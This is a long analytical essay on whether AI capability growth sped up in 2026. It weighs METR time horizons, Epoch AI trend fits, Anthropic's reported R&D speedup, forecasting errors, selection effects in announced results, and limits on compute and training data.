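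If a model has a 50% horizon of four hours and β is 0.6, it would succeed at 65% of two-hour tasks and 35% of eight-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon would be 48 minutes. The four hours are the time a person would need, not the time the model spends working. The horizon also applies only to tasks like METR's, which come with complete instructions and an automatic scorer.

Researchers usually describe growth in time horizons by how often the horizons double, but some doublings are easier than others. Nguyen and Fithian found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI models than two-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models after GPT-4 passed through this easy range, so their horizons probably rose faster than their ability. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the measured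 horizons have grown exponentially.

The growth rate is also more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated both, allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the human times are systematically wrong by as much as one engineer typically differs from another, the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger engineers attempted the harder tasks. If they did, METR's times for those tasks are too short, and the latest models are better than their horizons indicate.

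### Did progress speed up when reasoning models arrived?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write code for machine-learning problems.

The researchers compared eight curves. The slowest-growing was a single straight line, and the fastest was a hyperbola, which would reach infinity on a particular date. A flexible curve can match past data closely and still predict badly, so they fitted each curve to the early data only and measured its errors over the next six months. They then added one more data point and repeated the test.

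A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, gave the best overall predictions of the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. On individual measures, several curves that keep getting steeper predicted nearly as well. The data therefore show that progress sped up, but not whether it sped up once or is still accelerating.

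These three measures are less independent than they look. The ECI includes mathematics and coding benchmarks, and METR's tasks are mostly software. Epoch AI notes that developers have targeted both areas and that a program can check the answers, which makes them well suited to RL. A training program can easily run code against its tests millions of times, but it can't test a choice of research direction this way because it takes months to learn whether the choice was good. If RL caused most of the speedup, models may have improved much less at work that can't be checked quickly.

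WeirdML was the exception, with no sign of acceleration. A single straight line predicted its scores best. A program scores WeirdML too, so whether a task is checkable cannot explain this result. Epoch AI suggests the reason is that WeirdML allows only five submissions and no outside tools, conditions that recent RL has not focused on. If so, progress sped up on tasks that resemble those developers train for, and checkable tasks are the easiest to train for. The WeirdML data also include only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, which may be too little to detect a change.

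Developers began using more RL, more inference compute and written reasoning within the same few months. Epoch AI's two lines combine the effects of all three, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of RL either.

### Why measurement is getting harder

By early 2026 the best models were close to the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The suite had few very long tasks, and METR had estimated, rather than measured, how long most of them take humans. When a model solves nearly all the shorter tasks, one or two results on the longest ones can change its estimated horizon by many hours.

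Even so, the estimate suggests that a recent forecast was too low. In January, Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, up from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. If the central estimate is right, Opus 4.6 achieved a large part of that increase within weeks.

METR responded with a new set of tests, published on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as open-ended tasks that call for judgment. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but the models were weaker at judgment than at coding.

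In one of the new tasks, models designed evaluations of AI systems. METR's researchers graded the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

Both results measure the current level of ability, not how fast it is changing. A design with one serious flaw may be as useless to a researcher as a design with ten, so models could improve a lot before anyone at METR accepts a design. Finer grades would reveal such progress, but they take more of an expert's time. Long tasks are also expensive to time, because METR would have to pay skilled people to work on each one for days or weeks.

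METR's update also includes its own capability index, the MCI. A capability index can use tests that nobody has timed humans on, but its points are harder to interpret than hours. Like the ECI, the MCI shows no break in early 2026, when OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall faster.

### A recent speedup at Anthropic

Two weeks earlier, METR had published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave outside researchers access to internal data and staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports its main estimate that scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to that month. The uncertainty range is about 1.3 to 3 times.

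METR believes most of the speedup probably comes from AI systems doing AI research. Outsiders cannot check its reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

Mowshowitz points out that the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models continue along a steeper path, which rules out a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview followed by growth at the old pace. The released models alone would not rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, plotted the same data in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.6 to 1.7 times the old one fits quite well. If Mythos Preview jumped ahead because it was a larger model, part of METR's 1.9 is a one-time gain from size and the lasting acceleration is smaller. METR is confident that faster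 growth in training compute did not cause the speedup, but dprkay thinks this claim could be about only the change in slope, which would leave room for a jump.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates how much AI would have to help researchers to double overall progress. If better methods normally account for 60% of progress and more training compute for 40%, and compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve about 2.7 times as fast for the total to double. In a simple model where labor and experiments matter equally and the compute for experiments is unchanged, labor has to increase by the square of 2.7, or about sevenfold. Cotra also allows for new ideas becoming harder to find and arrives at roughly tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speedup at about twelvefold. The closeness of these two estimates gives METR's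 explanation some support, although people may overestimate how much a tool helps them, and Cotra calls the calculation very uncertain.

nostalgebraist, who observed that each lab's ECI trend has sped up only once, proposes a simpler explanation: Anthropic adopted large-scale RL on reasoning later than OpenAI and got the same speedup later. Both trends became about twice as steep. OpenAI's speedup in 2024 put it in the lead, so the whole frontier appeared to speed up. If AI research had sped up twice, first through reasoning models and then through AI agents, some lab should now be progressing about four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each of these two labs has had one doubling. Nobody credited OpenAI's speedup in 2024 to coding agents, which were not yet good enough to help much.

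The similar size of the two speedups is a good reason to take this explanation seriously. But Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, months before its trend changed, so the explanation works only if RL at Anthropic became large some time after that release. METR saw Anthropic's internal RL data and still attributed most of the speedup to AI, but its reasons are redacted. According to dprkay, METR's assessment quotes an Anthropic researcher who favors a factor other than AI, and Anthropic redacted the name of that factor.

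One year of noisy scores is too short a record to separate the two explanations, but further data should help. If Anthropic adopted large-scale RL late, its scores should keep rising at the new rate. If AI is doing more and more of the research, Anthropic's gains should speed up again, and OpenAI, whose researchers also use agents heavily, should have a second speedup of its own.

### Everyday visual tasks

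Much ordinary work depends on vision, which is not one of the five areas the ECI covers. *HumanSightBench* (2026) tests vision with 2,876 short-answer questions that people find easy, on skills ranging from reading text in images to following objects. It argues that such a test should establish which questions people can solve without regard to how models perform. A test made up of questions that models had already failed would exaggerate their weakness.

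The models were consistently weak on these questions. This weakness matters little in mathematics and security, where the results are strongest, because proofs and source code are text.

### Naam's comparison with company data

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that benchmark horizons greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. Naam compares them with data on how OpenAI's and Google's own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, Naam's benchmark horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same model and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available on September 1, Naam's benchmark estimate is 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply that, at that success rate, OpenAI's staff could rely on AI only for tasks of up to about 12 minutes, and Google's staff only for tasks of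 up to about nine minutes.

Naam's explanation is that benchmarks are tidier than real work because their designers need tasks with a clear right answer. Data from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) support the idea that the kind of task matters a lot. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models. Without human help, they completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours.

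That last figure is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI can handle only 12-minute tasks. At a 50% success rate, OpenAI's internal horizon must be roughly two to four hours. The 12-minute figure therefore depends heavily on the choice of an 80% success rate. A few tasks that no model could complete would be enough to produce it, such as requests that leave out necessary information or ask for something that cannot work. The table shows this effect for a hypothetical model with a 50% horizon of four hours on feasible tasks and β = 0.6, as in the earlier example.

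| Share of tasks that are impossible | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 hours | 48 minutes |
| 10% | 3.1 hours | 22 minutes |
| 15% | 2.6 hours | 10 minutes |
| 20% | 2.2 hours | none |

The model is equally capable in every row. With 15% impossible tasks, its 80% horizon falls to about a fifth of its original length, while its 50% horizon falls only to about two-thirds. This resembles OpenAI's data, though it does not prove that OpenAI's tasks include that many impossible ones. Naam anticipates this objection, as well as the objections that the ECI may be the wrong measure and that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. The reason a task failed matters little to someone deciding whether to rely on an agent, so Naam's figures remain a useful warning about reliability, but they are a weaker guide to how capable the models are.

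Naam's benchmark horizons are also estimates, converted from ECI scores into METR's unit. METR's original plot ended with Claude Mythos in May. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 already covered a twelvefold range, and the conversion for later models adds more uncertainty. An error of that size could explain part of the 33-fold gap, but probably not all of it. The ratios of 133 and 177 are less fair because they compare the best model from any company with the models that OpenAI and Google staff were using.

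Naam's most important claim for judging progress is that the gap is growing, since OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts. A constant gap would only mean that real work is harder than benchmarks. But the tasks also changed during those months. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), published in September, reported that OpenAI's researchers were giving agents increasingly complex tasks and that the agents were succeeding more often. It also said that OpenAI's system could carry out some well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. If people hand over harder work as models improve, success rates at a given task length will rise more slowly than ability. OpenAI could measure this effect by running each new model on the same sample of past internal tasks.

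## Should these results be treated as a trend?

The results of 2026 are good grounds for expecting AI models to improve further at mathematics and computer security, but weaker grounds for predicting how fast they will improve or what will happen in other fields. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because several labs made gains over the same period and the gains spanned two fields. But labs choose which successes to announce, and developers may be able to make some of these gains only once.

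### Several labs, two fields

OpenAI and Anthropic both proved VP ≠ VNP in late November, and both reported weaknesses in cryptography in December. If only one lab had made these advances, the cause could have been a lucky idea or one exceptional employee. If two labs each solve a problem at an independent, random time within a year, the chance that they finish within a week of each other is about 4%. One such coincidence could be luck, but repeated ones suggest a common cause.

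More capable models may explain why these results appeared so close together, but there are other possible explanations. The labs read the same papers and hire from each other, and a lab with a finished result has a reason to publish when a rival does. A published success also shows others that a problem is within reach. Alpöge's last stage of work on the Riemann hypothesis began after OpenAI announced its weaker theorem about the zeros of the zeta function. So the labs' results are not independent, and two announcements in the same week are weaker evidence of a trend than two independent results would be.

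Models also improved at mathematics and security in the same months, and often the same models improved at both. Mythos Preview attacked both software and the HAWK signature scheme, and versions of Astra solved open mathematical problems and broke into AISI's hardest network. A method that worked only for proofs would not help a model move through a company's computers, so something more general must have improved. Still, work in both fields requires long chains of correct steps and suits RL because programs can check many of the results. The joint improvement is therefore strong evidence of progress on long, checkable tasks, but much weaker evidence of progress on other kinds of task.

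### Earlier announcements of a wall

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was a smaller improvement over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3. Within days, Bloomberg reported that Google and Anthropic were also getting less than they had hoped from new models. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early champion of scaling, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on social media that "there is no wall".

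OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It charged developers 30 times as much per input token as it did for GPT-4o, and Altman warned that the model was giant, expensive and unlikely to top the benchmarks. Many users saw little improvement, and smaller reasoning models beat it at mathematics and coding. In April, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its API. Critics took all this as confirmation of the November reports.

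OpenAI's researchers also tested the model on the company's internal codebase. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the model's development, quotes one of them calling this the team's best held-out test. The team joked that "a model is its monorepo loss" (a monorepo is a single repository for a company's code). On the chart OpenAI published in 2026, which uses the same kind of test, GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than any earlier OpenAI model.

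OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024, about a month after the first reports of a scaling wall, and the best score on FrontierMath rose from 2% to 24%. It reached 40.7% by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, as only incrementally better than earlier models, but by enough to cross an "invisible capability line" beyond which many harder coding problems became solvable.

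The reports of November 2024 were therefore right that pretraining had stalled at OpenAI, where loss hardly changed for another year, but it was wrong to conclude that capability would stall too.

The past failed announcements that progress had hit a wall are weaker evidence for continued progress than they may seem. If progress does stop one day, every announcement before the last will have been wrong, so we would see a string of failed announcements whether or not a plateau is close. The record does show that a disappointing model or a flat pretraining curve at a single company is poor evidence of a plateau, because developers had other ways to improve their products. It doesn't show whether they will always find a new source of gains when an old one runs low. Reasoning models arrived just in time, but a single case isn't enough to estimate how often developers will succeed.

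### Forecasts that were mostly too low

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with the results. The general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Only the leaders of AI companies tended to be too optimistic, and not by much. Events they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

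| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
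| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves an open problem on the level of the Millennium problems | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054 | 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for both benchmarks in the table were more optimistic than most people's but still far too low. Todd gave a major mathematical result of this kind a 7% chance by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who expected such progress, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

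Todd identifies two mistakes behind these numbers. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misread low benchmark scores. On an S-shaped curve, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much improvement as going from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who expects one two-point gain to be followed by another will therefore guess far too low once the score reaches the steep part of the curve.

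Both mistakes affect many questions at once, so the surprises in the table are not all independent. Someone who expected the slower trend would have been wrong about mathematics, coding and time horizons for the same reason. The results also depend on the choice of forecasters and questions. Epoch AI examined a different set of forecasts for the end of 2025 and found that the median forecast was almost exactly right on FrontierMath, at 40%, and fairly close on most of the other benchmarks. The exception was Cybench, a security benchmark, where the median was 20 percentage points too low. Most forecasters also expected little effect on GDP and employment by now, and Todd agrees they were right.

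Some forecasts have erred in the other direction. Todd cites a review which found that events overall have moved only 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that describes very rapid progress, although the scenario underestimated revenue. Todd's ranking of the groups is less well supported than the general finding. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers forecasts that 169 people made in 2022. Superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well on 38 questions about several kinds of risk.

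Forecasters have repeatedly guessed too low, which is a reason to distrust forecasts that assume a return to the slower trend of 2023, but we can't infer from their errors when the faster trend will end. Forecasters can also overcorrect after a mistake, and Todd suspects they already have in one forecast, a median of $225 billion for AI revenue at the end of 2026.

### How repeated attempts can look like progress

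A lab that publishes only its successes can appear to have a better model when it has only made more attempts. Suppose there are 1,000 open problems and a model has a 0.5% chance of solving each one per attempt. If it tries every problem once, it solves about five. If it makes ten independent attempts at each, its chance of solving a given problem at least once is 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 4.9%, so it solves about 49. The lab can then announce almost ten times as many results, although the model is no more capable.

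Real problems vary in difficulty, which limits the effect. The last column of the table describes a second list, where the model has a 10% chance of solving each of 50 problems and no chance of solving the other 950.

| Attempts at each problem | Solved if every problem has a 0.5% chance | Solved if 50 problems have a 10% chance and the rest none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 49 | 33 |
| 100 | 394 | 50 |
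| 1,000 | 993 | 50 |

After one attempt, the two lists look the same. After 100 attempts, the model has solved everything it can on the second list, and only a better model would solve more.

Making many attempts and keeping the successes works only if the attempts can be checked quickly and reliably. Ten attempts at each of 1,000 problems produce about 50 valid proofs and 9,950 failures, and without a checker a person would have to find the valid ones. Lean checks proofs automatically, so the objection is most serious in mathematics, the field with the most impressive results.

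OpenAI's October release is a useful test because the number of problems is known. The model fully solved about 6% of roughly 4,000 problems. Repeated attempts could explain this, since a model with only a 0.5% chance of success per attempt could solve as many with about 12 attempts at each problem. At the prices that Leech and colleagues estimated, this would cost between $5 million and $50 million, which OpenAI could afford. OpenAI reports that nearly all the results came from one agent working from one prompt, but this rules out repeated attempts only if OpenAI ran each prompt once rather than picking the best of several runs.

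Some successes would take more attempts than any lab could afford. A model that makes errors on 2% of steps and cannot repair them completes a 500-step proof about once in 24,000 tries, and a 2,000-step proof about three times in a billion billion. A lab could afford enough attempts to complete the shorter proof, but not the longer one. If a model does complete very long proofs, a single attempt must have become much more likely to succeed, either because the model makes fewer errors or because it repairs more of them.

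A lab could rule out the effect of repetition only if it fixed the list of problems in advance, gave old and new models the same number of attempts and the same budget, and published the failures. AISI's test on Zero Energy comes close. AISI reported every completed run, and the two Astra models succeeded in all 23, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. If the Astra models succeeded only rarely, selection could not have produced this result. The objection is therefore weak against the security tests, somewhat stronger against the October mathematics results, and of unknown strength against the most famous proofs, because the labs have not disclosed how many attempts at other famous problems failed.

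### METR's search for a speedup in discoveries

Selective announcements matter less if one counts all the discoveries in a field. Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush did this in METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?*, published in August 2026. They collected every public record they could find of vulnerabilities, solved mathematical problems and improved algorithms, and looked for a change in slope around January 2026. They included discoveries whether or not AI was credited, so the counts also cover work in which people used AI without mentioning it. AI agents gathered and analyzed the data, and METR warns that some errors probably remain.

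The clearest change was in vulnerabilities. The table converts the partial counts for 2026 into yearly rates.

| Software | Disclosed in 2025 | Disclosed in 2026 | Yearly rate compared with 2025 | Credited to AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by August 5 | 11 times | 46% |
| curl | 9 | 36 by June 24 | 8 times | 42% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by August 4 | 2.8 times | 11% |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by August 11 | 2.5 times | 1% |

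In Firefox and Microsoft's products, credited AI discoveries account for only a small part of the rise in disclosed flaws. People may have used AI without crediting it. METR raises the possibility that they also searched harder by ordinary means because they feared what attackers with AI would find. The number of serious flaws grew less than the total number of flaws. The number that attackers are known to have used grew more slowly still, rising 10% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while disclosures rose 45%. That gap may narrow, because attackers often take months to exploit a published flaw.

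In mathematics, METR found a likely speedup that was hard to measure. Researchers posted 743 new combinatorics papers to the main preprint server in July 2026, about twice the monthly average for 2025, but not every paper contains a discovery. On five older lists of open problems, AI had helped to settle only three entries in 2026. One was the Jacobian conjecture, to which Alpöge and Claude found a counterexample. Another list, of 78 problems in computational geometry, showed no sign of AI. Solutions to Erdős's problems became more frequent, but the rise began in 2024, and METR has no good explanation for that. METR's note came out before the autumn results, and djbinder's later count of the most-discussed problems is much stronger evidence of a speedup.

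METR found no clear speedup in the third field, the improvement of algorithms. It tracked seven long-running efforts:

- **Small language models.** Competitors try to train one to a fixed loss in the shortest time. AI has contributed five improvements, a small share of the total.
- **Image recognition.** A similar contest uses a standard set of small pictures. The company Hiverge used AI to cut the record of 2.59 seconds by about 23%, which is not unusual for that contest.
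- **Chess.** The program Stockfish has gained around 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no recent change. A language model has contributed one small speed improvement.
- **Planning and scheduling.** METR followed a commercial solver for such problems and a public library of hard examples. Neither showed faster progress.
- **Text compression.** Nobody had improved on the record in a prize competition since October 2023.
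- **Matrix multiplication.** The best proven bound on the number of steps has hardly moved since 2010, and people found every improvement.

In efforts to improve algorithms, a program can measure each result in seconds or hours. Such quick checks are usually what helps AI most, but if they were enough to produce rapid discovery, progress on algorithms should have sped up too.

METR suggests several reasons why other areas had not shown a similar speedup. People spend heavily on AI searches for vulnerabilities and may spend much less on chess engines. Some problems may be harder for language models or have received less attention in training. AI companies also have strong reasons to keep better training methods secret, and Anthropic has limited how much its public models help with building frontier language models. If secrecy is the main reason, the speedup exists but outsiders cannot see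 it. Some projects, such as chess engines and compression programs, may also have little room left to improve because experts have refined them for years.

### Easy problems and checkable problems

Some of the year's mathematical results may come from a backlog of problems, with models solving the easiest first. After OpenAI's model had solved about 234 problems on its list, the remaining ones were harder for it, so a second pass with the same model would solve far fewer. The number of solutions per month can therefore fall sharply while the model's ability stays the same, and a new model can produce another burst.

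Extrapolating from such counts could overestimate or underestimate future progress, because nobody knows how the difficulty of open problems is distributed. If each equal gain in ability brings another 200 problems within reach, steady improvement produces a steady stream of results. The same improvement looks like an explosion if many problems lie just beyond the current limit, and like a plateau if few do. In August the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki made an extreme prediction, quoted by METR, that AI would completely solve about 99% of current questions by the end of 2026. With a few weeks left, however, djbinder counts a record 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems as resolved.

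The argument is weaker against the claim that ability has jumped. Experts had failed for decades to prove the Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP, so neither was easy by human standards. They may have been easier for AI than other famous problems, but the models of 2025 still could not prove them. A model that solves more problems on a fixed list than its predecessor has improved, whatever order it solves them in.

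Generalizing to other fields is harder to defend. Most of the strongest results come from tasks with checkable answers, and in METR's newer tests models were weaker at judgment than at coding. Progress on algorithms has also been uneven, so even checkable fields do not all speed up together, as Epoch AI also found with WeirdML. The 2026 results are therefore best treated as a forecast for fields where answers can be checked reliably and the labs invest heavily. Medicine, management and most of the social sciences lack a reliable check because the outcome of a decision may take years to appear.

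### Was 2026 a one-time catch-up?

Progress may also have been fast because RL took up only a small share of spending on compute, so developers could multiply it cheaply. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, estimates that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once RL takes up a sizable share of that spending.

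gw attributes the sudden drop in loss to OpenAI's backlog of pretraining research, which would be a second reserve of this kind. The first use of very long reasoning was a third. All of them would raise capability quickly for a year or two, after which it would grow only as fast as the underlying inputs.

The difference matters a great deal for forecasts. Suppose a model's time horizon is 12 hours. If it grew tenfold a year, it would reach 1,200 hours, or 30 working weeks, after two years. At METR's older estimate of 3.3-fold growth a year, it would reach about 130 hours, or just over three working weeks. Both would be continued progress, but plans based on the first figure would overestimate the time horizon by a factor of nine if the second were correct.

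There is little sign of the slowdown so far. Growth in the ECI and METR's own capability index has not slowed in 2026, and the scores of Anthropic's models have risen faster since late 2025. The prediction could still prove right, since it allows until the end of 2027. Gains from a new source, such as AI systems that help with AI research, could also hide the end of gains from an old one. METR attributes most of Anthropic's speedup to such systems. The catch-up argument is the best reason not to assume that the pace of 2026 will last for several years, but it gives no reason to expect progress to fall below the older rate.

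### The Stanford panel's case for limits

An expert panel credits scaling with the main advances in generative AI over the past five years, but concludes that scaling is now meeting limits on data and compute. The panel says these limits are shifting the frontier toward reasoning and inference compute. Its 12 members, chaired by Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, wrote the third five-yearly report of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), published on November 10, 2026 (Smith, 2026, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*).

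According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, the panel gives two reasons. Good unused data is becoming scarce, and the computation behind frontier models has become too expensive. The panel expects developers to turn to smarter algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning instead.

This claim is about one method and does not predict that AI will stop improving. In the same report, the panel calls the pace of the past five years unprecedented and expects the next five to be just as surprising if that pace continues. Stanford HAI, which hosts AI100, published its *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) the same year, and OODA Loop's *The 2026 AI Index Report* summarizes the index's conclusion as "accelerating, not plateauing". The two publications are compatible because the index describes what models can do, while the panel's warning is about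 the method developers use to get those capabilities.

The panel warned that its report "will be out of date by the time you read it". OpenAI published its loss chart 12 days later, and Anthropic's followed on December 4. Both charts count against the idea that the frontier has moved away from pretraining. OpenAI's base models improved more in 2026 than in the previous three years combined, and Anthropic's newest internal model has the lowest loss in its series. A panel that looked only at OpenAI's progress from 2023 to 2025 would have had good reason to think the frontier had moved away from pretraining, since reasoning produced most of the gains in that period.

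Other parts of the panel's forecast fare better. The panel expected smarter algorithms, which fits Anthropic's disclosure that it trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. It also fits that Opus 5.5 probably matched a larger model within months. Work outside the largest labs also suggests that algorithms are improving. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, from the AI company Magic, describes tests of base models on private code that the company had kept out of training. The tenfold figure is for Magic's own method, which it has an incentive to present favorably. But Magic also estimates that two competitors' models, Kimi K3 and Meta's Muse Spark, are 2.5 and 3.3 times as efficient as the older Kimi K2. Gains like these reduce the cost of reaching a given loss, so loss can keep falling even if compute is expensive.

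Compute will still become a constraint if spending has to keep growing at its current rate. Three more years of fourfold annual growth would raise Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure from nearly $10 billion a quarter (nearly $40 billion a year) to roughly $2.5 trillion a year. The panel is surely right that spending cannot grow this fast for long, though the labs had not reached the limit when the panel wrote.

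The panel's argument about the shortage of data is the one that the new figures test least. A lower loss shows that the labs found some way to train better base models, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has disclosed how much fresh human text it used, how often it repeated the same text, or how much of its training text other models generated. If synthetic text can replace human text, the shortage may hardly matter. Otherwise, the labs could still lower their loss for a while through better filtering and more efficient methods, and the loss curves would not show in advance that the supply was running out.

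## What would count as evidence of a plateau?

A plateau is a large and lasting fall in the rate at which models gain ability. Outsiders would have trouble telling what caused one. Public scores could level off because developers ran short of chips, money or training text, because each increase in scale brought less improvement, because the tests had become too easy, or because companies stopped releasing their best models. Scaling itself would have stopped working only if the improvement from each increase had shrunk.

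| Cause | Sign that separates it from the other causes | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs stop growing | Compute or fresh text levels off, but each training run still does as well as forecast | Outsiders, roughly |
| Returns fall | Compute keeps growing, but training runs do worse than forecast | Mostly the labs |
| The measure saturates | Scores bunch near the top of one test, while a harder test still separates new models from old | Outsiders |
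| Labs hold models back | Scores of unreleased models keep rising | The labs and any auditors they admit |

### Chips, memory and money

Growth in AI hardware has already slowed. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with about sixfold in 2023. Capability scores have risen faster since 2024 than before, so slower growth in chip sales has not yet meant slower progress.

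Those figures cover only new chips, and the old ones keep working. Suppose sales had always grown 2.5-fold a year and then stopped growing. Installed capacity would still rise by about 92% in the first year, 48% in the second and 32% in the third, so progress would slow gradually. Labs could also move chips from other work to training. Anthropic, for example, trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations and uses much of its capacity for experiments and customers.

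Memory chips may run short sooner. The market researcher IDC, whose forecast *Android Authority* reported in December, says supply agreements and locked-in AI orders now take about half of the available memory capacity. So far makers of phones and computers have borne much of the shortage. But if AI already takes half, diverting all the rest would only double its supply. If AI's memory needs grew 2.5-fold a year, in step with its computing power, it would use up the other half in about nine months. After that, growth would depend on new factories and on designs that need less memory.

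Share prices are a poor measure of the resources going into scaling, because a company can keep building while its shares fall. The main index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November 2026, according to *24/7 Wall St.*, and Reuters reported that investors worried about financing and about returns on AI spending. Cancelled chip orders and shelved data centers would be better evidence that those resources were shrinking, but they would affect new models only after a delay.

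A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* expected the recent growth in training compute to continue until 2026, when the first one-gigawatt data center campuses for a single AI company would be finished. If growth slows after that, the models of 2027 and 2028 should be the first affected. Smaller gains in those years would be weak evidence about the returns to scale unless it were also known how much compute was used to train the models.

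### When does the text run out?

The most widely cited estimate of the supply of text is *Will we run out of data?* (2024), by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI. They estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, adjusted for quality and repeated use, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to be training on all of it between 2026 and 2032, a period that has now begun.

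Anthropic's disclosure about compute suggests that its runs are well short of the limit. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 18 trillion tokens, or 6% of the estimated stock. Developers often use far more text per parameter to get a smaller, cheaper model. At 200 tokens per parameter, the same run would need about 58 trillion tokens, or 19% of the stock.

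| Tokens per parameter | Text needed for 10²⁶ operations | Largest run the stock allows | Time to reach it if runs grow threefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 trillion tokens | 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations | about 5 years |
| 200 | 58 trillion tokens | 2.7 × 10²⁷ operations | about 3 years |

The most useful text will run out well before the total does, because there is much less of it. For example, there is far less text on research mathematics than on celebrities. Without the gains from better data, the yearly improvement in efficiency in Patel and Han's experiments would have been about 1.24-fold instead of 1.9-fold.

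Developers have two main ways to respond to a shortage of human-written text. They can train on text written by other models, or they can spend more on reinforcement learning, which needs problems and a way to check the answers but little new human text. Both work best where a program can check the output, as it can for code and proofs, but neither is an obvious substitute for new facts about the world.

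A data shortage should affect some kinds of text before others. Loss on code might keep falling while loss on new books or news articles levelled off. OpenAI and Anthropic both measure loss on their own code, which is probably one of the last places where a shortage would appear.

### When a better model is not worth its price

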